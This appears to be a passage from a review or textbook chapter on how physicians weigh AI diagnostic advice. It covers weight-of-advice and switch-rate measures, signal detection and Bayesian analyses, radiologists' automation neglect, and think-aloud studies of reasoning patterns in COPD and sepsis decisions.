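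The design favored selective prediction in one respect, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong, so it would let some wrong ones through and hide more of the correct ones. But practice may reduce the number of treatments clinicians miss when the AI withholds its prediction. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the rest. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

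A system can also leave doubtful advice visible and mark it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had trained in AI. As in the first trial, the researchers planted errors in three of six cases, this time in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points.

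Here both groups received the same flawed advice, so the difference between them measures the warning's effect more directly than the first trial measured automation bias. But the physicians got the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating together, and either could have caused the difference. The researchers also calculated the rating from the judgments of three other language models, so physicians who saw a red light had in effect received a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. Giving some physicians only the accuracy figure, and others a general warning to check every recommendation, would show whether physicians had become better at judging the advice or had simply followed the second opinion.

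## Measuring how far physicians rely on the advice

A physician puts a patient's risk of a complication at 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent, and settles on 30 percent. The two estimates were 40 points apart and the physician moved 10 points towards the AI, so the weight of advice is 0.25. The general formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

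The most common measure of advice taking, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), gives a physician 0 for ignoring the advice, 1 for adopting it outright, and 0.5 for settling halfway between the advice and their own first estimate. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) puts the usual average between 0.2 and 0.3, so people give most of the weight to their own first estimate.

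### Where weight of advice misleads

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers have to leave these cases out, even though a physician who estimated 20 percent and receives advice of 20 percent may feel much surer. When the advice is very close to the initial estimate, a small revision can produce a large weight. If the advice is 22 percent and the physician moves from 20 to 24, the weight is 2, although the estimate has changed by only 4 percentage points.

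The weight can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the advice is 60 percent, a physician who moves from 20 to 70 percent has a weight of 1.25, and one who moves from 20 to 10 percent has a weight of −0.25. Researchers often drop such values or count them as 1 and 0, but counting −0.25 as 0 treats a physician who moved away from the advice as one who ignored it. A weight above 1 can reflect good reasoning. Suppose the initial probability of pneumonia was 50 percent, the physician's reading raises it to 70 percent, and an AI using entirely separate information puts it at 80 percent. Because the two findings support each other, the correct combined estimate is about 90 percent, which gives a weight of 2.

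The same average weight can result from different individual responses. A group averages 0.25 if every physician moves a quarter of the way toward the advice, but also if one in four adopts it and the rest ignore it. In the opening example, everyone in the first group would end at 30 percent, while a quarter of the second group would end at 60 percent and the rest would stay at 20. If physicians treat patients whose risk is above 50 percent, nobody in the first group would treat this patient, but a quarter of the second group would. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice taking in two stages. A person first declines, adopts or compromises, and only those who compromise then choose a weight in between. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examine these strategies in a meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*.

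The weight may also depend on how far the advice is from the initial estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that earlier studies all found that people gave less weight to more distant advice, but argues that their designs were poorly suited to testing this. If the pattern holds, physicians will give less weight on average to an AI whose advice is often far from their own estimates than to one whose advice is usually close, even if they think equally well of both.

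A low weight of advice is a mistake only if a higher weight would have made the estimate more accurate. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* examines how much weight advice should get in numerical estimates. If the physician and the AI are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight depends on how large each one's errors usually are. It is 0.5 if they are equally accurate and 0.8 if the physician's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's. The usual weight of 0.2 to 0.3 is too low in both cases, but the rule works better for quantities such as a tumour's diameter than for probabilities, as the pneumonia example shows.

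### Switch rates in yes-or-no decisions

When a diagnosis is yes-or-no, a physician cannot move partway toward the AI's advice, so researchers measure reliance by counting decisions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, or switch rate, is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

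These measures can be compared using the earlier example, in which the physician is right in 80 percent of cases, the AI is right in 90 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 720, only the physician in 80, only the AI in 180, and neither in 20, so they disagree in 260. Physician A switches to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. Physician B keeps the correct diagnosis in 60 of the 80 cases where only the physician was right, and switches to the AI's answer in 70 of the 180 cases where only the AI was right.

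*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) splits the switch rate by whether the person's initial judgment or the AI's advice was correct. Relative AI reliance is how often a person corrects a wrong initial judgment when the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a correct initial judgment when the advice is wrong. Both rates exclude cases where the initial judgment and the advice agree.

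| | Agreement with AI | Switch rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 74% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 800 |
| Physician A | 87% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 850 |
| Physician B | 83% | 35% | 39% | 75% | 850 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 900 |
| Perfect discrimination | 92% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 980 |

Physicians A and B have the same accuracy and agree with the AI nearly equally often. B switches less often, which on its own suggests only that B is more stubborn. Only the two split rates show that B, unlike A, has some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

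That ability would matter if the AI were less accurate elsewhere. If its accuracy fell to 60 percent at another hospital and both physicians kept the same two rates, physician A would make 700 correct decisions and physician B 767. Measuring only accuracy at the original hospital would not have revealed this difference.

### When over-reliance beats selective judgment

A physician who always follows the AI gives up all 80 correct diagnoses that it contradicts, which is the worst possible record of over-reliance, but still makes 50 more correct decisions than physician B. B keeps 60 of those 80 diagnoses but fails to correct 110 of the 180 wrong diagnoses that the AI would have corrected. To do better than the physician who always follows the AI, B would have to correct more than 120 of the 180 while still keeping 60 of the 80.

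Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn against equating reliance with accuracy. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often can raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that people can over-rely or under-rely on an AI and still do better than it would alone.

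The example assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that the physician's errors are independent of the AI's. If both found the same cases hard, they might both be wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, even if their overall accuracies were unchanged. A physician who could perfectly distinguish correct from incorrect advice would then make 940 correct decisions instead of 980. Always following the AI would still yield 900.

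Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the best attainable score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Physician A followed the AI in 130 conflicts. Choosing those 130 perfectly would have given 930 correct decisions, compared with the best attainable score of 980, so A lost 50 decisions by following the AI too seldom and another 80 by following it in the wrong cases. Physician B followed the AI in only 90 conflicts, and choosing those perfectly would have given 890 correct decisions. B therefore lost 90 decisions by following the AI too seldom and 40 by following it in the wrong cases. Training B to trust the AI more would help somewhat, but A mainly needs help recognizing when to follow it.

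A score of 980 requires knowing who is right in every conflict, which the scan and the history may not show. Guo and colleagues therefore use the score of their rational decision-maker as the best attainable score. When every case is different, they can only estimate this score within bounds.

Guo and colleagues' method changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve performance because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than they should have, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

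### What the split rates add to experiments

Reporting only one of Schemmer's rates can mislead, because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people corrected more of their own mistakes when the explanation included examples than when it only pointed out important features. But people who saw examples also abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who had no explanation.

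A single score that combines both kinds of success has the same problem as accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

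The split rates also need careful reading. Schemmer and colleagues tested theirs on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants corrected 29.6 percent of their wrong answers when the advice was right and kept 71.9 percent of their right answers when it was wrong.

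When wrong advice conflicted with their first answer, participants without explanations kept that answer in 71.9 percent of cases. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but they switched only slightly more often when the advice was right, so they mostly stuck to their first answer either way. Participants shown explanations that highlighted influential words switched in 38.9 percent of conflicts when the AI was right and 30.6 percent when it was wrong, which is better evidence of judgment. However, the increase in corrections was only just statistically significant, and about 55 percent of final answers were correct in both groups, which is close to guessing.

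The split rates can also miss cases when there are more than two possible diagnoses. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* applied them to lay people choosing between a cold, influenza and dengue. If a person says cold, the AI says influenza and the patient has dengue, neither rate counts the case because both answers are wrong, although the person may still switch. Raees and Papangelis note that there is limited research on whether such measures are valid across domains.

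### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people tell a signal from noise when the evidence is uncertain. In a conflict with the AI, the physician has to detect whether the AI is right. Switching to right advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm. The theory uses the rates of both to separate how well the physician can tell right advice from wrong, called sensitivity, from how much evidence the physician requires before switching, called the threshold or criterion:

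sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Physician A switches in half of the conflicts whoever is right, so A's sensitivity and threshold are both 0. Physician B has a hit rate of 39 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent, which gives a sensitivity of 0.39 and a threshold of 0.48. The positive threshold means B is reluctant to switch.

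The theory also predicts how B would do with a better threshold. Because the AI is right in 180 of the 260 conflicts, B should switch unless there is strong evidence that the AI is wrong. With a sensitivity of only 0.39, B would almost never have such evidence. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, B's best policy is to switch in about 98 percent of conflicts, which yields 900 correct decisions, practically the same as always following the AI. B would need greater sensitivity to gain much from exercising judgment. The best possible score rises to 913 at a sensitivity of 1 and to 944 at 2.

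The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If giving up a right diagnosis did 2.25 times as much harm as keeping a wrong one, the 80 diagnoses at risk would matter as much as the 180 that the AI could correct, and B would have no reason to favour the AI's advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes".

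Measuring one physician's sensitivity requires many conflicts. If the physician never switches to wrong advice, the false-alarm rate is 0 and its z-score is infinite. The standard correction adds half a case to the number of false alarms and one to the number of opportunities. A physician who resisted wrong advice in all 20 cases then has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but one who resisted it in both of only two cases has a rate of 17 percent. In an experiment with only two wrong recommendations per physician, such as the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, the correction would largely determine the result.

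Physician B is fairly realistic. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including two in which dermatologists assessed skin lesions and two in which endoscopists looked for lesions in the colon. Averaged across all ten, people adopted the advice in 34 percent of cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases where they were right and the advice was wrong. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.43 and would give 845 correct decisions in the 1,000 cases. Berger and colleagues conclude that people follow AI advice too rarely and are poor at telling right advice from wrong.

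In one proposed arrangement, nobody has to judge the AI's advice. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

The gain was probably limited because people and the AI found some of the same cases hard. If the second physician were also right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the arrangement would produce 928 correct decisions in the 1,000 cases. In Berger's data, the second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of conflicts where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 percent of conflicts where it was wrong. At those rates, the total would be 885, below the 900 from always following the AI.

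### What a Bayesian physician would do

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the existing odds of disease by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is in a patient with the disease than in one without it.

Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and the AI is right 90 percent of the time in both sick and healthy patients. If the AI finds no disease, the odds are 9 to 1 against the disease. A physician who is right 80 percent of the time and thinks this patient has the disease contributes odds of 4 to 1 in favour. The combined odds are 9 to 4 against, so the AI has a 69 percent chance of being right, which matches the 180 out of 260 conflicts in which it is right. But if the physician sees a clear sign on this scan that favours the disease by 20 to 1, the combined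 odds are 20 to 9 in favour, and the physician should overrule the AI.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives a similar recommendation from signal detection theory. The best strategy uses two thresholds, requiring less evidence to report a problem when the system has raised an alarm than when it has not. A physician who reads scans with the same threshold in both cases makes no use of the AI's advice.

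The Bayesian rule also explains why weight of advice alone cannot show whether a physician gave the advice enough weight. The physician in the earlier example started at 20 percent and moved to 30 percent after the AI estimated 60 percent, a weight of 0.25. If the two used separate information, the correct final estimate depends on how common the complication is among similar patients. If 20 percent of them have it, the physician's own assessment added nothing to the usual rate, while the AI found evidence that multiplies the odds by six, so the physician should have moved all the way to 60 percent. If half of them have it, the physician found substantial evidence against the complication and the AI found only weak evidence for it. The correct final estimate is then 27 percent, so a weight of 0.25 was slightly too much.

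Both calculations assume that the physician and the AI use separate information, which is unlikely when both are working from the same image. In that case, multiplying the odds would count some of the evidence twice.

### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured 227 professional radiologists against the Bayesian standard. This is the August 2026 version of the 2023 paper on automation neglect mentioned earlier, with the same main conclusions. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. They used a slider to report how likely each condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

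To see how radiologists update their opinions, the researchers had 68 of the participants assess the same patients with and without the AI. Of these, 33 assessed each patient again at least two weeks later, so that they would have forgotten the AI's earlier prediction, and the other 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers used the average verdict of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the history, as the correct answer.

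The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, so they gave the predictions some weight. Yet on average their probabilities came no closer to the experts' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought them 4 percent closer.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also tended to improve when they had been unsure themselves, and to get worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent. A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI would not do worse on average with more information, because useless information would not change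 their estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' updating with two weights, one on the AI's evidence and one on the radiologist's own. Both apply to the logarithm of the odds, and both equal 1 for a Bayesian who also accounts for any overlap between the two sources of evidence. In the best-fitting model, the weight was 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologists' own. The lower weight on the AI's evidence is the automation neglect. In the example where 20 percent of similar patients have the complication, a physician with these weights would move from 20 to 32 percent instead of to 60. The 0.26 is close to a typical weight of advice, but it is a share of the evidence the AI supplied, while weight of advice is a share of the distance between two estimates.

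Some readings got worse because radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this by itself. A radiologist who does that, but is otherwise Bayesian, still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, though not far enough, which is better than not adjusting it at all.

Suppose a condition affects 10 percent of patients, and a faint shadow on an X-ray leads the radiologist to put the probability at 60 percent. The AI analyses the same X-ray and gives a probability of 30 percent. Because that is three times the 10 percent base rate, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence would go from 60 to 67 percent, using the estimated weights. But the radiologist's 60 percent already takes the shadow into account, so a lower estimate based on the same shadow may well be a reason to reduce it.

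To check this explanation, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how each AI prediction should have changed the radiologist's estimate and how it would have changed the estimate of someone who ignored the overlap. In 22.5 percent of readings, the two changes went in opposite directions, and the AI prediction moved radiologists' estimates 4.2 points further from the experts' on a 100-point scale. In another 25 percent, ignoring the overlap led to a change that was in the right direction and not too large, and radiologists' estimates moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining half, the change was in the right direction but could be too large, and their estimates moved 3.2 points further away. These effects almost cancel out. Models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap also fitted the data much worse than models in which they ignored it.

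The experts' verdict may be wrong, but the results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the five experts leaned clearly one way, and when they used other definitions of the correct answer. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, which is evidence against the idea that fear of liability made them willing to raise a probability but not to lower it. The researchers had not registered the updating model in advance, so its results are less conclusive than the finding that AI did not help on average.

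The weights also varied among radiologists, so they describe the group better than any individual, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve on average with AI. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for generative AI.

Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated who should diagnose each case. For the condition they examined most closely, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), the best division gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. Even when a missed diagnosis was very harmful, this division involved radiologists in only 51 percent of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

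Whether training could bring that about depends on why radiologists gave the AI so little weight, which the experiment did not establish. Agarwal and colleagues say the radiologists may have reasoned badly, or reasoned correctly from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. A radiologist who thinks the AI is less accurate than it is, and one who knows its accuracy but sticks too closely to their own first impression, could move the slider by the same amount.

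## Finding reasoning patterns by having physicians think aloud

A slider records a radiologist's final estimate but not the reasoning behind it. To study that reasoning, researchers use the think-aloud method, in which people say what they are thinking while they work. The researchers then code the transcript, labelling each step with the kind of thinking it expresses. Jussupow and colleagues used this method in the COPD experiment and found five interaction patterns, which are recurring sequences of reasoning steps that physicians go through when dealing with AI advice.

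### How the COPD experiment worked

The main experiment had 47 novices, of whom 26 were medical students with about four years of training and 21 were physicians with up to a year of clinical experience. The researchers later added 21 more novices, who saw the advice last, and 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. Four of the radiologists did the original version and eight did the version with the advice last.

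Each participant diagnosed three real patients, two with COPD and one without. A radiologist and a lung specialist had picked these patients as clear-cut cases. For the first patient, participants saw only the CT scan. For the other two, they also saw a table of lung measurements that software had predicted from the scan, and a line presented as the AI's recommendation, either "COPD" or "NO COPD". The researchers had written this line so that each participant got right advice on one patient and wrong advice on the other, in random order. The scan and the table always pointed to the right diagnosis. Participants had heard that the AI was 90 percent accurate, and none questioned whether the advice really came from an AI.

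Participants first practised thinking aloud on a training task. Researchers in such sessions try not to interfere. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, the researcher stepped in only if a clinician had been silent for about ten seconds. The COPD participants spent about two and a half minutes on each patient, then rated their confidence in the diagnosis and their satisfaction. In an interview at the end, they described their experience of the advice.

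### From sentences to patterns

Two researchers labelled every sentence in which a participant took a new step. They took some of the labels from naturalistic decision making, a theory of how people make complex decisions in practice. In this theory, a person quickly forms a first interpretation of the situation, called a frame, and relies on it until something doesn't fit. The person then looks more carefully and either keeps the frame or changes it. In the COPD experiment, the frame was the initial judgment, and the AI's advice was usually what didn't fit.

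The researchers drew the other labels from the transcripts. These concerned metacognition, a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking. In self-monitoring, physicians assess how well they are doing, and in system-monitoring, they assess how well the AI is doing. Either can rest on a general belief or on the details of the case. A physician who says "Even though I'm not an expert" is stating a general belief about their own ability, while one who asks why a measurement is 0 percent if the patient has COPD is checking their own reasoning about the case. A physician may also trust the AI because it has learned from data, or may try to work out which measurement led to its answer. The researchers also labelled attempts to control the process, such as avoiding looking at the advice, returning to the scan or wishing for a colleague's opinion.

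The labels researchers choose limit which patterns they can find. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* describes a study in which researchers sorted 2,155 think-aloud sentences by the clinical information they concerned, such as signs, values and missing information. With those labels, researchers can see what clinicians pay attention to, but not whether clinicians are questioning themselves or the software.

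### The five patterns

In confirmation, the advice agrees with the physician's view, and the physician keeps that view after a brief look at the data. In data-based confirmation, the view comes from the scan and the measurements. Participant 11 noticed large dark areas on a scan and a lung density that was "much too low", and diagnosed COPD, as the AI had. In AI-based confirmation, the physician starts from the advice. Participant 31, who was wrongly advised that a healthy patient had COPD, remarked that the base of the lung looked "relatively normal" and that there was less damage than in the previous patient, but still diagnosed COPD.

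The other four patterns begin with a conflict. In belief conformity, the physician settles it by a general belief about who is more likely to be right, without going back to the data. Some physicians ignored the AI. Participant 12 noted that it recommended no COPD and added, "But, I'd still say it is COPD." More of the novices favoured the AI. One of them, Participant 20, mentioned earlier, had correctly leaned towards COPD until she saw the tool's advice. She wondered how accurate she and the tool were, said that in a clinic she would ask an expert, and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

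In self-justification, the physician goes back to the data, but only to retrace the steps that led to the first diagnosis. For example, a physician who diagnosed COPD because of dark areas on the scan might look at those areas again, confirm that they are dark, and reject the AI's advice without considering what could support it.

In system-justification, the physician tries to account for the AI's answer but does not re-examine their own. Some support the AI by looking for a reading of the data that fits its advice. Participant 11 saw clear signs of COPD in one patient, but the AI wrongly advised that the patient did not have it. He decided that the patient had emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD, "rather than COPD". Others explain the AI's advice away by looking for a reason it might have made a mistake. Participant 17 concluded that one density value in the table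 had caused the AI's mistake, and another participant thought the image had not displayed properly. Both were right to reject the advice, but their explanations were wrong, because the values were consistent with the right diagnosis and the image had displayed correctly.

In active consideration, the physician re-examines both their own answer and the AI's. Participant 18 deliberately made her own diagnosis, COPD, before looking at the advice. When she saw that the AI disagreed, she looked for signs that it was right and noticed that the air pockets were less obvious than in the previous patient. She then rechecked the scan from top to bottom and kept her diagnosis, which was correct.

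Jussupow and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to a conflict between physicians' belief in their own ability and their belief in the AI's. If one belief is much stronger, physicians follow it, a pattern called belief conformity. Otherwise they return to the data. Those who then monitor only themselves end up in self-justification, those who monitor only the AI in system-justification, and those who monitor both in active consideration.

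### Which patterns lead to errors

The table shows where each pattern normally leads in a yes-or-no diagnosis.

| Pattern | What the physician does | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-based confirmation | Keeps a view based on the data | Right | Wrong |
| AI-based confirmation | Takes the view from the AI | Right | Wrong |
| Ignoring the AI | Keeps the first diagnosis | Wrong | Right |
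| Favouring the AI | Switches | Right | Wrong |
| Self-justification | Usually keeps the first diagnosis | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| Supporting the AI | Switches | Right | Wrong |
| Explaining the AI away | Keeps the first diagnosis | Wrong | Right |
| Active consideration | Keeps or switches after comparing both | Usually right | Usually right |

In the transcripts, physicians reached the same decision in very different ways. Three of the patterns count as a refusal to switch. In ignoring the AI, the physician never rechecked the scan; in self-justification, the physician rechecked only their own reasoning; and in explaining away, the physician invented a fault in the AI.

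Physicians were less confident when the AI disagreed with them, whether or not it was right, but the size of the drop depended on the pattern. Confidence averaged 3.47 for physicians who used data-based confirmation, 2.80 for those who supported the AI, 2.13 for those who used self-justification and 1.81 for those who favoured the AI. Physicians who used self-justification were unsure even though many of them had reached the right diagnosis, and half of those who favoured the AI would have liked to consult a human expert.

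Physicians who explained the AI away averaged 3.34, about the same as the 3.30 for active consideration, and were the most satisfied. Finding an explanation for the AI's supposed mistake seems to have reassured them as much as actually comparing the two answers would have. Asking physicians how sure they were would therefore not help a hospital identify those who had checked properly.

### Accuracy and the break-even point

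The novices in the main experiment diagnosed 76.6 percent of patients correctly without advice, 90.5 percent with correct advice and 54.6 percent with wrong advice. The drop with wrong advice was statistically significant, but the rise with correct advice narrowly missed significance. Of the 44 novices who saw wrong advice, 20 ended with the wrong diagnosis. Only 8 had started with it, so at least 12 switched to it from a correct diagnosis.

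Because a good system would make far fewer mistakes, Jussupow and colleagues also estimated how the novices would do with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time:

0.9 × 90.5% + 0.1 × 54.6% = 86.9%

This is about 10 points better than without advice. The same figures give the accuracy at which the AI would neither help nor harm. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, the break-even point is where

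*a* × 90.5% + (1 − *a*) × 54.6% = 76.6%

so *a* = (76.6 − 54.6) ÷ (90.5 − 54.6), or about 61 percent. An AI that was right less often than that would make these novices worse.

On these figures, novices with AI advice would outperform the AI alone only if its accuracy was below about 85 percent. A 90-percent-accurate AI would get 90 percent of diagnoses right by itself, but 86.9 percent with the novices. The extrapolation supports giving novices a good AI, but in that case it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that physicians and AI together are better than automation alone.

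Both calculations assume that physicians would respond to each piece of advice in the same way if errors were rarer. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely makes mistakes, and miss the few it makes. The novices received only two pieces of advice and had little chance to discover that half of it was wrong, so they may have behaved much like new users of a 90-percent-accurate system, but they had not spent months with one that was nearly always right. A 90-percent-accurate AI would still have helped them even if they weren't vigilant. If they had caught none of its errors but responded to right advice as before, they would have been right 81 percent of the time.

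The comparison with unaided diagnosis is a bigger problem. Without advice, participants saw only the scan, but with advice they also had the table of measurements, which always pointed to the right diagnosis. The table alone might have raised their accuracy above 76.6 percent. If so, the advice contributed less than it seems and the true break-even point is higher. Participants also always diagnosed the unaided patient first, so practice may have helped them with the other two. The 76.6 percent comes from only one diagnosis by each of 47 people. If the true figure were 70 percent, the break-even point would be 43 percent; if it were 80 percent, it would be 71 percent.

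### Advice last, and more experienced physicians

The 21 novices who saw the advice last were less likely to base their diagnosis on the AI than in the main experiment. They were much more likely to ignore the advice when it conflicted with their own view, and none explained it away. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the first group, with or without advice. The order seems to have changed their reasoning more than their accuracy, although a group of 21 is too small to rule out a sizeable difference in accuracy.

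Most of the harm in the main experiment came when physicians gave up a view that was already right. Adopting the AI's view at the start may have been a smaller problem. The novices' first views were right in 81 percent of cases with right advice and 82 percent of cases with wrong advice. If many novices had taken their first view from the AI, those views should have been right much more often when the advice was right.

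The next table compares participants by experience. The last column applies the break-even calculation to each group.

| Group | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 81% | 87% | 46% | 85% |
| Novices with clinical experience | 71% | 95% | 65% | 22% |
| Experienced radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% | 100% |

The break-even points vary so widely mainly because the groups are small. Among the 12 radiologists, one more correct diagnosis would raise a percentage by 8 points. The 61 percent for all the novices is therefore only a rough guide to this experiment, and a hospital could not use it as a standard when buying a system.

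The reasoning patterns of experienced radiologists and novices differed more clearly. None of the experienced radiologists based their first view on the AI. They considered more alternative diagnoses than the novices did and often ignored advice that conflicted with their own view, even when it was correct, which may be why correct advice did not improve their accuracy. When the conflicting advice was wrong, they went back to the data more than novices did, but were not significantly more accurate. Experience seems to have protected them from adopting the AI's answer at the start, but some later supported the AI by finding a diagnosis that fitted both its advice and their own assessment.

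Jussupow and colleagues recommend training novices to read the data themselves, so that they can check the AI's advice early on. They recommend training experienced physicians to examine both their own reasoning and the AI's, so that they don't dismiss good advice.

### Doubts about the method

Thinking aloud may change the reasoning that researchers want to observe. A physician who has to talk may check the scan more carefully than usual, or invent a reason for a decision made on instinct. The COPD experiment had no silent group for comparison. The novices' unaided accuracy was close to the 80 percent that the researchers cite for physicians in practice, which is slightly reassuring, but the patients were different. Thinking aloud also reveals only what people put into words. A physician who never mentions the AI may have ignored it, or may have been influenced by it without noticing.

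Each participant received advice on only two patients, so the experiment can't show whether someone who favoured the AI once would do so again. Participant 11 followed a different pattern for each patient. Only 8 of the 42 novices who saw right advice had started with the wrong diagnosis, so there is little direct evidence of how novices come to reject advice that would have corrected them. The researchers drew up the patterns from these same transcripts, which doesn't show whether other coders would sort the transcripts in the same way.

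The mock advice and clear-cut patients probably made active consideration seem more effective than it would be in a hospital. Everything except the advice pointed to the right diagnosis, so a physician who looked again with an open mind would usually find it. With an ambiguous scan, a careful comparison could easily lead to the wrong answer. Real AI errors also have causes, such as a poor image or an unusual patient, and a physician who suspects one of these may be right. In this experiment, any such explanation was wrong because the advice was made up.

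Favouring the AI was also partly reasonable, given the accuracy the researchers had promised. Jussupow and colleagues acknowledge that active consideration takes more time and may not always be the most efficient choice for a busy physician. They do not settle when it is worth the effort.

### Patterns in intensive care

Later studies have found some of the same patterns with other tasks. Rosenbacke analysed 330 think-aloud decisions and also saw unsure physicians switch to an AI's wrong diagnosis, and others stop looking once the AI had confirmed their mistake.

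Treatment decisions leave more room for compromise than a yes-or-no diagnosis. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while choosing treatment for four patients with sepsis. They chose the first patient's treatment without AI. For the other three, an AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done. Because the best treatment was uncertain, the study describes how clinicians used the advice but not whether they were right to use it that way.

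Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the AI in about 42 percent of decisions when they saw its recommendation, compared with 33 percent when they did not. The transcripts showed large differences between clinicians, even though the AI's overall influence appeared small. Seven ignored the AI throughout. Two accepted some part of every recommendation, and three either followed it completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve negotiated, accepting the parts they agreed with. One of these twelve had no strong objection to a small dose of a vasopressor, but would have started with fluids and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond.

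Participants in the COPD experiment had to choose between two answers, so they could not formally negotiate. But the physician who diagnosed emphysema "rather than COPD" did something similar, as did the experienced radiologists who looked for a diagnosis that fitted both views. In a yes-or-no task, a wish to compromise may go unnoticed or be mistaken for deference to the AI.

Clinicians in both studies also wanted more evidence than the researchers allowed. In the intensive care study, 11 of the 24 clinicians mentioned examining the patient at the bedside, for example with ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help. One said he would do this if the AI disagreed with him. Many of the COPD novices who favoured the AI had wanted an expert's opinion. Outside an experiment, some of these conflicts might end with a new test or a conversation instead of a choice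 between the physician's judgment and the AI's.

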